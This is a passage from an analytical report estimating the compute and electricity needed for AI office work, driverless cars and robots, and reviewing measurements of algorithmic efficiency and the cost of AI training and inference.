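These rates roughly match the range for a workday-equivalent. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's compute, or some 8 million H100-equivalents, so a total of 6 billion tokens a second works out to about 2.7 million tokens an hour per H100-equivalent. A million tokens takes about 0.4 H100-hours, and 25 million takes about 9. However, a Meta employee who uses a million tokens a day still works all day, so the two cases show how much AI people use in their jobs, not how much it would take to do those jobs.

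The comparison leaves out several large factors, some of which cancel. In this table, each row adds one change to the row above:

| Assumption | Need ÷ capacity at 1 million tokens a day | Need ÷ capacity at 25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, with even demand all day | 1.9 | 48 |
| All AI chips sold by then, at the same efficiency | 0.8 | 19 |
| Half of them reserved for training and other work | 1.5 | 39 |
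| Everyone works the same eight hours | 4.6 | 116 |
| The larger stock expected at the end of 2026 | 1.9 | 46 |

The last row nearly matches the first only by coincidence. The row for working hours overstates the need, because office workers live in different time zones. Counting older chips as equal to Blackwell probably overstates capacity. In the last row, capacity grows only as fast as the number of H100-equivalents, but Li found that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as fast in a year. On that measure, the needs in the last row would fall to roughly 1 and 25 times capacity.

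The number of chips needed also depends on the size of the model. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit margin, while Kimi's developer charges little more than its costs. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs nearly four times as much to produce, and the first case would need nearly four times as many chips with that model. This factor doesn't apply to the second case, because a worker with $300 a day gets 25 million tokens only by choosing the cheap model. At current prices, a billion people spending $300 on each of 250 working days would pay $75 trillion a year, nearly two thirds of the world's economic output, so that much AI would be unaffordable even if the chips existed.

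In the low case, a few times the chips now available would be enough for a billion office workers to use AI about as much as Meta's staff do, and the existing chips might suffice. The high case would need more chips than a few years of growth could supply, unless the compute needed per token fell sharply.

### Electricity for an AI workforce

Another way to test the scale of an AI workforce is to work out how much electricity it would use. An energy engineer's model from 2026 does this from prices:

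electricity per workday-equivalent = tokens × price per token × share of price spent on running the model × share of that spent on electricity ÷ price of electricity

Its central values are about 12 million tokens per workday-equivalent and $1.40 per million tokens, or about $17 per workday-equivalent. Providers spend about 60% of that, or $10, on running the model, including about $1.20 (12% of the $10) for electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), $1.20 buys about 20 kWh. A billion digital workers, each working 250 days a year, would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 15% of the world's electricity.

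The first version of the model assumed about 140 million tokens per workday-equivalent at about $5 per million, or $700 a day. With the other factors unchanged, a billion workers would have used some 210,000 TWh, more than six times the world's electricity. A reader then pointed out SemiAnalysis' data on analyst work, which imply roughly 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The engineer lowered both assumptions, which cut the result by a factor of about forty.

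Even the lower estimate is probably too high, because the electricity price it assumes conflicts with its figure for electricity's share of cost. That share comes partly from an example one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $35 billion to build and $1.3 billion a year to power. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.8 TWh, so its electricity costs about 15 cents per kWh. Dividing the $1.3 billion by the estimate's price of 6 cents gives about 2.5 times as much electricity as the data centre uses. At 15 cents, a workday-equivalent takes about 8 kWh and a billion workers use about 2,000 TWh a year.

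The chips' power draw supports the correction. OpenAI ran about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 0.5 to 10 H100-hours take about 0.5 to 11 kWh, plus whatever cooling adds. The corrected figure of 8 kWh is within this range, but the original 20 kWh is well above it. For a billion workers, the range is about 140 to 2,750 TWh a year.

Both methods depend mainly on the number of tokens per workday-equivalent, for which the engineer allowed a range of 0.5 to 70 million. SemiAnalysis' figures come from analyst and software work. Work that needs more judgement, or a long memory of earlier decisions, may take many more tokens. The result for such work could be several thousand terawatt-hours, but the measurements so far do not support an estimate that high.

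### Signs of shortage in 2026

In 2026 the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in less than five months. Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times. In May it also agreed to pay its rival SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. A year's rent at that rate would be more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud compute in 2025.

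Google is probably an even clearer case of a company paying extra because compute is scarce. It owns more AI compute than any other company, yet it agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. Epoch AI presumes these are Blackwell chips, and cites surveys from August 2025 in which a GB200 cost $3.30 an hour and a GB300 $3.96. Those prices were for long contracts, and Google's rent may cover other services, but a threefold difference is hard to explain unless chips ready for use were scarce.

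There is also evidence that some chips are spare or idle. SpaceX could rent out these chips only because its own laboratory could do without them. In mid-2026 its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the deals with Anthropic and Google cover at least 560,000. Worldwide, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, which is comparable to everything the five leading laboratories used. Most were presumably waiting for installation. In early 2025 many GB200 systems stood unused for months because their racks overheated, and buyers sometimes order chips before they have anywhere to put them.

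Spare capacity looks even larger when estimated from token counts. If the 5 billion tokens that all providers process each second include eight input tokens per output token, about 560 million are output, which is under 3% of what Blackwell chips could supply for short requests. The share is about 3% of capacity for medium-length requests, at 25 input tokens per output token, and about 8% for long ones, at 128. These percentages would be much higher if the 5 billion counted only output tokens, but providers usually count both.

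Chip prices can rise despite so few tokens for several reasons. Many of the tokens probably come from models larger than Kimi, and providers need chips for training as well as for serving. Real services are also less efficient than test runs, and many chips belong to companies that use them for something else. In 2026, the laboratories whose models were most in demand seem to have been short of installed chips, even though the world as a whole had capacity for many more tokens, and their customers ran into usage limits. The world stock of chips is therefore the wrong figure to compare with demand for one laboratory's best model.

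### What a count of workers leaves out

The 7 million figure covers only work that GPT-5 can do. An AI agent might reconcile a firm's accounts in minutes but be unable to settle a dispute with a supplier, so the firm would still need its accountant. OpenAI's chips could therefore do millions of workdays of reconciliation without replacing any accountants. As models improve, the figure comes closer to measuring how many whole jobs AI could do. It may also understate what AI contributes, since models can do some tasks that no person could.

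The estimate of 7 million digital workers covers all the tokens OpenAI could produce, but ChatGPT's users and outside developers were already using most of them. To use that many digital workers for office work, OpenAI would have had to stop serving its existing customers or find more chips.

A daily total also doesn't show how much of the work has to be done immediately. Four billion ChatGPT messages a day is 46,000 a second on average, but people send more in the afternoon than at four in the morning. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, a provider with enough capacity to serve everyone in that hour has half of it free on average over the day.

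Even in the busiest hour, a provider cannot fill every chip without making people wait. In the simplest textbook model of a queue,

average time to an answer = time the work itself takes ÷ (1 − load)

where load is the share of capacity in use. At 50% load an answer takes twice as long as the work itself, at 80% five times and at 95% twenty times. A large data centre does better than this, because it can send each request to any free machine, but its waiting times also rise steeply as it approaches full load.

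If a provider keeps the load on its chips at 80% in the busiest hour, and demand in that hour is twice the average, then the average load is 40%. The provider therefore needs 2.5 times as many chips as it would to meet average demand at full load. Unless the utilisation figure already allows for this, only about 2.8 million of OpenAI's 7 million digital workers could respond promptly at any hour. The other 4.2 million could do work that can wait until night, such as checking a large body of code. Anthropic offers incentives for off-peak use to try to move such work into the quiet hours.

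## Estimating compute for driverless cars and robots

Unlike an office worker's agent, a driverless car approaching a pedestrian cannot wait in a queue when a data centre is busy. Its maker therefore has to choose a computer that always responds in time, and the car has to carry that computer.

### Time, heat, age and lost connections

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, and its computer has roughly that long to turn camera images into a decision. Average response time, a reasonable measure for a chatbot, is a poor one for a car because a single late decision can cause a crash. Batching, which processes several users' requests together, doesn't help because a car's computer has only one user.

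The computer also shares a battery with the motor. An electric car uses very roughly 18 kilowatts at a steady 100 km/h, so a 2-kilowatt computer would cut its range by about a tenth, and by more in slow traffic. A walking robot has less power to spare. In 2022 Tesla announced a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery for its prototype humanoid robot, Optimus. A 130-watt computer would use 45% of that charge in an eight-hour shift, and the robot would have to get rid of the heat without a data centre's cooling.

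Cars also last 10 to 20 years, according to MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars could be a huge driver*, so a chip that engineers pick today must run software that nobody has written yet. When a laboratory releases a better model, by contrast, it can run the model on new chips for all its customers at once.

Running the model in a data centre would avoid most of these limits, but mobile connections add delays and sometimes fail. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, therefore computes driving decisions on board its cars, which contact remote staff only about unusual situations. But when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the answers came late, and some cars stopped in the road.

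### From response time to chip speed

Two calculations give the minimum hardware. The first applies the 2N rule to every token the model handles for one decision, and the second counts how often the chip must fetch the parameters from memory:

- rated speed needed = 2 × parameters × tokens per decision ÷ (time allowed × utilisation)
- memory speed needed = bytes of parameters × passes per decision ÷ time allowed

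Reading all the camera images takes one pass through the network, and each token the model then writes takes another.

A hypothetical driving model has 1 billion parameters of one byte each. It has 100 milliseconds to process 2,000 tokens from eight cameras (250 each) and write its planned path as 10 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, processing the images takes 4×10^12 operations, or 4×10^13 per second, and writing the path adds almost nothing. At 30% utilisation, the chip needs a rated speed of about 130 trillion operations per second. It also needs a memory speed of at least 110 gigabytes per second, because it must read the model's 1 gigabyte of parameters 11 times, once for the images and once for each written token.

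The memory bandwidth required depends heavily on the model's design. If the model produced the whole path in a single pass, 10 gigabytes per second would be enough. A forecaster who knows only the number of parameters can therefore be wrong about the bandwidth by a factor of ten or more. Enlarging the model to 10 billion parameters would multiply both the compute and the bandwidth required by ten.

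### The computers in Tesla's and Waymo's cars

Tesla has sold cars with several generations of driving computer and has announced two more. It recently renamed the chips from AI4, AI5 and AI6 to SI4, SI5 and SI6, but most reports still use the older names.

| Computer | In cars from | Rated speed per chip | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 (HW3) | 2019 | 72 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 68 GB/s as announced, about 28 GB/s in use |
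| AI4 (Hardware 4) | 2023 | No official figure on the same basis | 224 GB/s |
| AI5 | Production expected in 2027 | 2,000 to 2,500 trillion, number format not stated | 72 GB |
| AI6 | Not announced | 80 times AI4 | 144 GB |

The AI5 figures and both memory sizes come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026), a brief Hungarian report. The AI6 multiple comes from Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*.

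The rated speeds in this table are not directly comparable. A chip multiplies 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit ones, so part of an announced gain may come from a change of number format. Makers also often quote speeds with "sparsity", meaning the chip skips multiplications by zero. This doubles the rated speed, but a model benefits only if its developers have set half its parameters to zero in a suitable pattern.

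Nvidia advertises its robot computer, Jetson Thor, at 2,070 trillion operations per second, a figure raised by both 4-bit numbers and sparsity. With 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, the speed is about 517 trillion. On that basis, Thor is about 7 times as fast as one HW3 chip. Using the advertised figure would give 29 times. A model that drives well with 8-bit numbers may also make more mistakes with 4-bit ones. Comparisons of arithmetic speed also leave out memory. Thor has about a quarter of an H100's 8-bit speed but only 8% of its memory speed.

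Tesla has twice sold hardware as sufficient for full autonomy and then found it was not. In 2016 the company told buyers that all the cars it was making had "full self-driving hardware", according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). Those cars later needed a new computer to run the self-driving software. An earlier Electrek report says that when Tesla tried to charge one owner for the computer, he sued, and a judge made the company pay.

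The replacement was HW3, which Tesla also described as sufficient. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, first conceded in January 2025 that it was not. In April 2026 he said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving and called memory speed the "chokepoint", according to Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reported that the cameras were also inadequate.

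At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December, Musk blamed HW3's weakness on a fault in the chip. Tesla had meant HW3 to have a third of AI4's memory speed, but it has only an eighth because of a flaw in a controller that another company designed. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) puts the number of affected cars at about four million, perhaps 300,000 of them owned by people who bought the self-driving package. Tesla had previously attributed the weakness to self-driving needing more compute than it expected, according to 凤凰网's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026).

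With the fault, at 28 gigabytes per second, the imaginary model above would take 390 milliseconds to make its 11 passes, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels almost 12 metres. At the intended 68 gigabytes per second, the passes would take 160 milliseconds, which is still too slow. AI4 would need about 50 milliseconds. HW3's rated arithmetic speed would also be too low, at a little over half of the 130 trillion operations per second required.

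The fault therefore probably doesn't account for the whole shortfall. Customers still have to supervise cars that use AI4, even though it has eight times HW3's effective memory speed. Tesla aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside the zones where its own taxis operate (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Until those cars drive unsupervised over a wide area, Tesla's record gives only a lower limit on the compute its approach needs. Better software may also make unsupervised driving possible on the same chip.

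Correcting such an error is slow and expensive. AI4's computer doesn't fit HW3 cars, so Tesla would have to design another board and install it in up to four million vehicles. Musk has suggested doing the work in "microfactories", using a later chip, and most recently offering a discount on a new car. Tesla also planned an improved AI4 with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 16 (Ro, 2026, *Tesla admits HW3 isn't enough for FSD*). WinFuture reports that Tesla has since dropped an interim chip, AI4.5, because of problems with memory speed.

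Waymo has cars on the road without drivers, so its computers would be better evidence, but it has disclosed much less about them. It has said they use server-grade processors and graphics chips, but it does not seem to have published a rated speed comparable with HW3's. It has been more open about its sensors. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and 13 cameras, down from 29 in the previous system, so it has fewer images to process.

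Waymo says it trains large models in data centres, then uses them to train smaller ones that can run in the car. A taxi company can afford a more expensive on-board computer than a private owner can, because its cars earn money for many hours a day.

### The electricity use of a billion cars

For office work, the compute needed depends on how many hours of work people want. Every car needs its own computer even if it stands in a garage for 23 hours a day, so

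on-board compute = number of vehicles × rated speed of each computer

Musk puts HW3's compute at about 4% of an H100's, which matches the rating of one of HW3's two chips. A billion cars at that level would have the compute of 40 million H100s. That is not far below the world's stock of AI chips, which will probably reach the equivalent of nearly 50 million H100s this month. With AI5, which HardverFokusz.hu compares to an H100, the same cars would have the compute of a billion H100s. If 100 million shared cars did the same driving, both totals would be a tenth as large.

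Electricity use depends on hours driven. Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions from a fleet's computers as

emissions = vehicles × power of each computer × hours driven × emissions per kWh

Sudhakar and colleagues found that a billion cars, each driving an hour a day with an 840-watt computer, would emit as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres did in 2018. The cars' computers would use about 307 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, compared with the 205 TWh they give for the data centres. Computers drawing 560 watts would match the data centres' electricity use.

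"Data Centers on Wheels" estimated the power of a car computer that did not yet exist, starting from the energy a graphics card used to process one image with a vision network. It multiplied this by the number of cameras and the images per second, then adjusted for the better efficiency of Nvidia's Orin, a chip for cars. A car that runs 10 networks on images from 10 cameras, 60 times a second, processes an image with a network 21.6 million times in an hour's drive. For a smaller workload of 8 cameras and 10 tasks, with 95% of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles driving themselves, the estimated average emissions from the onboard computers were about twice those of data centres.

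News coverage often repeats the study's limit of 1.2 kilowatts per car, which is easy to misread. In 90% of the simulated cases, the fleet's emissions match those of data centres at some level below 1.2 kilowatts per car, so a fleet at 1.2 kilowatts would usually exceed them. With the study's average inputs, the two match at about 0.9 kilowatts.

The doubled emissions imply about 1.8 kilowatts per car. Tesla said when it introduced HW3 that the computer used 72 watts, 25 times less. A billion cars at 72 watts would use 26 TWh a year. HW3 has proved too weak, and WinFuture cites a report that AI5 and AI6 draw so much power that Tesla is looking at versions for cars that use less. But the study's workload was a guess at what full autonomy would take, run on hardware not specialised for it, and 1.8 kilowatts looks high for a private car.

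The study also leaves out sensors, chip manufacturing and model training. The researchers acknowledge that they scaled between chips using rated operations per watt, an imperfect measure for the reasons given above.

### What robots run and how developers train them

A general-purpose robot has to follow instructions such as "clear the table" in places it has not seen before. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually start with a model trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Well-known examples from 2023 to 2025 include Google DeepMind's RT-2, the open model OpenVLA, Physical Intelligence's π0, and Helix from the robot maker Figure.

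| Model | Parameters | How often it runs | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | 55 billion in the largest version | 1 to 3 times a second | Google's chips, over a network |
| OpenVLA (2024) | 7 billion | About 6 times a second | One desktop graphics card |
| π0 (2024) | 3.3 billion | About twice a second, planning up to 50 movements ahead | One desktop graphics card |
| Helix (2025) | 7 billion, plus 80 million | 7 to 9 times a second, and 200 times a second | On the robot |

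The models that run on driverless cars and robots are small next to the leading language models, mainly because they have so little time to produce each output. A robot's arm may need new commands 50 to 200 times a second. To run 200 times a second, a 7-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would have to read 1,400 gigabytes per second from memory. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer built for robots, can read 273 gigabytes per second.

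Figure's Helix system divides the work between two models. The large model interprets the scene about eight times a second, which takes roughly 56 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the small model controls the body 200 times a second, which takes another 16. Physical Intelligence has its model plan a second of movement at once, which takes less compute but makes the robot slower to react if someone moves an object it is reaching for.

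Measured by 8-bit speed, 100 million robots with one Thor each would have as much computing power as about 26 million H100s, more than half the total of the world's present stock of AI chips. That is a lot for a role that hardly exists yet, though each Thor draws at most 130 watts and costs far less than an H100.

Training robot models has taken very little compute. OpenVLA took a reported 21,500 hours on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, which is about 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It was built on Meta's language model Llama 2, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule that training took another 8×10^22 FLOP. The total is about one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Nvidia reported that the main training of GR00T N1, its 2025 model for humanoid robots, took about 50,000 H100-hours. That much computing would cost about $125,000 at the rental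 price assumed earlier.

### Whether robots lack data, better bodies or compute

If robots lacked only compute, developers with access to thousands of times more of it would presumably have used it. Many roboticists think robots lack data. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, calculated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a leading language model. Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, which would take 14 months to play continuously. The comparison is loose, since an hour of video and an hour of reading provide different information, but recordings of robot movements aren't readily available on the internet the way text is.

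Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued the same year that developers were also collecting the wrong kind of data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. If he is right, a larger model trained on more video would still be clumsy, and progress depends on better hands and sensors.

Reliability also limits robots, whatever the size of the model. A robot that does one task a minute and succeeds 99% of the time fails about five times in an eight-hour shift. If a person has to help after each failure, the robot saves much less labour than its success rate suggests. Worn joints and broken fingers cause further interruptions that more compute cannot fix.

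Others expect larger models to need far more compute once the data exist. The company Generalist reported in 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, 27 times as much as π0 used. In its tests, models of about 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Waymo's researchers, using 500,000 hours of driving recordings, showed that predictions of traffic improved with training compute along a power law, as in language models, and that simulated driving improved too. Both companies have a stake in scaling, but their results fit what happened with text.

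Compute can also partly replace missing data. Nvidia used simulation to produce 780,000 artificial examples for GR00T N1 in 11 hours, which it counts as equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. If developers come to rely on simulation, a shortage of data will increase demand for compute.

For now, the evidence suggests that data and hardware limit robots more than training compute does, because developers can afford much larger training runs than they have published. Thor would take about 260 milliseconds per pass to run a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, which is too slow to control an arm directly. Robots also need enough memory, which Micron, a memory seller, estimates at 200 gigabytes each, according to HardverFokusz.hu. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla has cut the memory planned for AI5 and AI6 by a third so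 that it can make more chips for Optimus. Musk expects hardly any effect on performance, but at one byte per parameter, a single AI5 chip could not hold a model much larger than 70 billion parameters.

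## Correcting the estimate for gains in efficiency

Each estimate so far depends on the methods of a particular year. The figure of 0.9 H100-hours for a workday-equivalent is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, and Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods would train a much weaker model than 10^29 FLOP with today's. A forecaster who doesn't correct an old requirement for these gains will expect machine learning to fill the role too late. A forecaster who assumes that the requirement will keep falling at the most recently measured rate may expect it too early.

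### Four gains that go by the name of efficiency

What a developer pays depends on two formulas, one for training and one for use:

- cost of training = training FLOP ÷ (utilisation × peak FLOP per dollar)
- cost per task = FLOP per token × tokens per task ÷ (utilisation × peak FLOP per dollar)

Better methods and data lower the training FLOP needed for a given performance. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from data. Inference becomes more efficient when it takes fewer FLOP per token or fewer tokens per task, for instance when a small model is trained to match a large one, or when an agent stops redoing finished work. Better chips raise the peak FLOP per dollar and per watt, and better software for the same chips raises utilisation.

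Chips' performance per watt and performance per dollar improve at different rates. Compared with an H100 at the rent assumed earlier, Nvidia's GB200 had 1.9 times the performance per dollar in 2025 and 1.7 times the performance per watt. Performance per dollar can also fall while the chip stays the same, as it did when rents rose in 2026.

Gains multiply if they act on different factors of the same formula. If new methods need a sixth of the training FLOP and new chips perform 1.9 times as many operations per dollar, the cost falls by a factor of about 11. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with fewer trips to memory, saves time without changing the number of operations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that measures of progress in FLOP leave such techniques out. A forecaster can therefore multiply by the savings from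 them as well.

Gains in training and inference efficiency overlap, because a smaller model takes less compute both to train and to run. Under Hoffmann's rule, a developer who needs only a sixth of the training FLOP will shrink the model and its training data each by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. The compute needed to run the model then falls by the same factor per token. A forecaster who has already measured a threefold yearly fall in inference compute would count much of the same gain twice by multiplying that figure by 2.4.

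Developers can also use more training compute to reduce inference compute, by training a small model for much longer. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that developers give leading models up to 100 times the training that Hoffmann's rule recommends, to keep them cheap to run. Inference compute then falls partly because training compute has risen.

Adjusting a count in H100-equivalents for faster chips can also count the same gain twice, because the unit already includes the higher peak speed of newer chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much in a year as its 8-bit capacity, and a count in H100-equivalents leaves out only that factor of 1.8.

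### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, list the models that reached it, and see how their training compute fell over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Because each line has only a handful of models, the method has produced estimates as extreme as 30,000-fold a year.

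Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used more data. A benchmark often lasts only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve rising from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope shows how quickly scores rise around that point. Fitting this to 1,324 scores gave each model one capability number. The original GPT-4 got 1.60 and GPT-5 got 2.65.

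They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods and data are. Compute tends to grow as methods improve, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k only within families of models that share the same recipe. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama, with an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. That offsets a fall in ln F of 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, so each year the same capability takes about a sixth of the compute it took the year before (e^1.77 is 5.9).

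The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give estimates of about fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models that used the best methods of their time, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

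The pace may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index, which uses the same method, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Reasoning models appeared at roughly the same time. A single yearly rate for the periods before and after such a break is a simplification.

### Few inventions, and larger gains at larger scale

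Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale, but lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues tested it on small models. They took a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and replaced its parts with older versions to see how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gives 21.7-fold. The measured gain from all of them together was only 7.9-fold, so even improvements to a single factor can overlap.

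Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 budget, gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Hoffmann's adds a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included adds a factor of 2.6.

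Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the total comes from the two changes that depend on scale. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP might have gained 20-fold. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found a 22,000-fold gain over the same years and attributed only about 20% of nine years' progress to the transformer.

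If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of what looks like a stream of inventions is a few inventions applied at larger and larger scale, and a freeze on compute would slow measured progress too. The measured gain also depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. In their analysis, as the training budget grows, the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts transformer rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

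These results are extrapolated a long way. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It adds that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily than scale would.

Patel and Han tested the role of data directly. They combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The newest recipe on the newest data was about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. This total is about a third of what multiplying the two separate gains would give. Small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones. Patel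 and Han also think better recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which does not show up as a reduction in compute.

Other estimates differ even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer, core training methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at the most efficient models from 2023 to 2025, gives a much higher estimate.

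| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core training methods since 2018, without the transformer | About 1.3-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, 2019–2025, small models | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Named inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
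| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | All training, for catching up | 16- to 60-fold |

The highest figures describe how fast a developer can match a capability that another model already has. The developer can do this by distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an early language model called BERT for 3% of its training compute. A developer who wants to match BERT does save that much, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

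If no system can fill a role yet, there is no capable model to distill from. The sixfold estimate excludes distilled models, so it is a better starting point for such a role than sixtyfold. Gains of roughly two- to tenfold a year seem a fair planning range, with the lower half more likely if training budgets stop growing.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the loss of Anthropic's models over time. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now the company's chief science officer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less, for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed the growth in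 ability mainly to algorithmic progress.

The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. According to a reply in that thread, "most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

Even so, 10^26 FLOP is only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching Grok 4 one year later would take about 8×10^25 FLOP. The disclosure fits that rate but only weakly confirms it, since Anthropic may have had better methods than xAI all along.

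Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The two claims are compatible because one training run is a small part of what a laboratory computes. At 40% utilisation, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days.

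Algorithmic progress therefore has a compute requirement of its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of it:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute with the same labour speeds up progress by 37%. With a tenth of the compute, the same researchers would progress at about 35% of their former speed. Both figures depend on assumed exponents, though Tadepalli says his main conclusion does not. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, but he argues that the share is under half after accounting for the extra research compute.

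The published curves also include real cases in which reinforcement learning made a model more capable without lowering its loss. 机器之心 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also a much lower score, 137 against 149.

### Why price is a poor guide to compute

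Prices are the easiest evidence on the cost of running a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower range, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

Only part of such a fall comes from using less compute. To isolate that part, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes the figure as 3.22-fold on a test of hard science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

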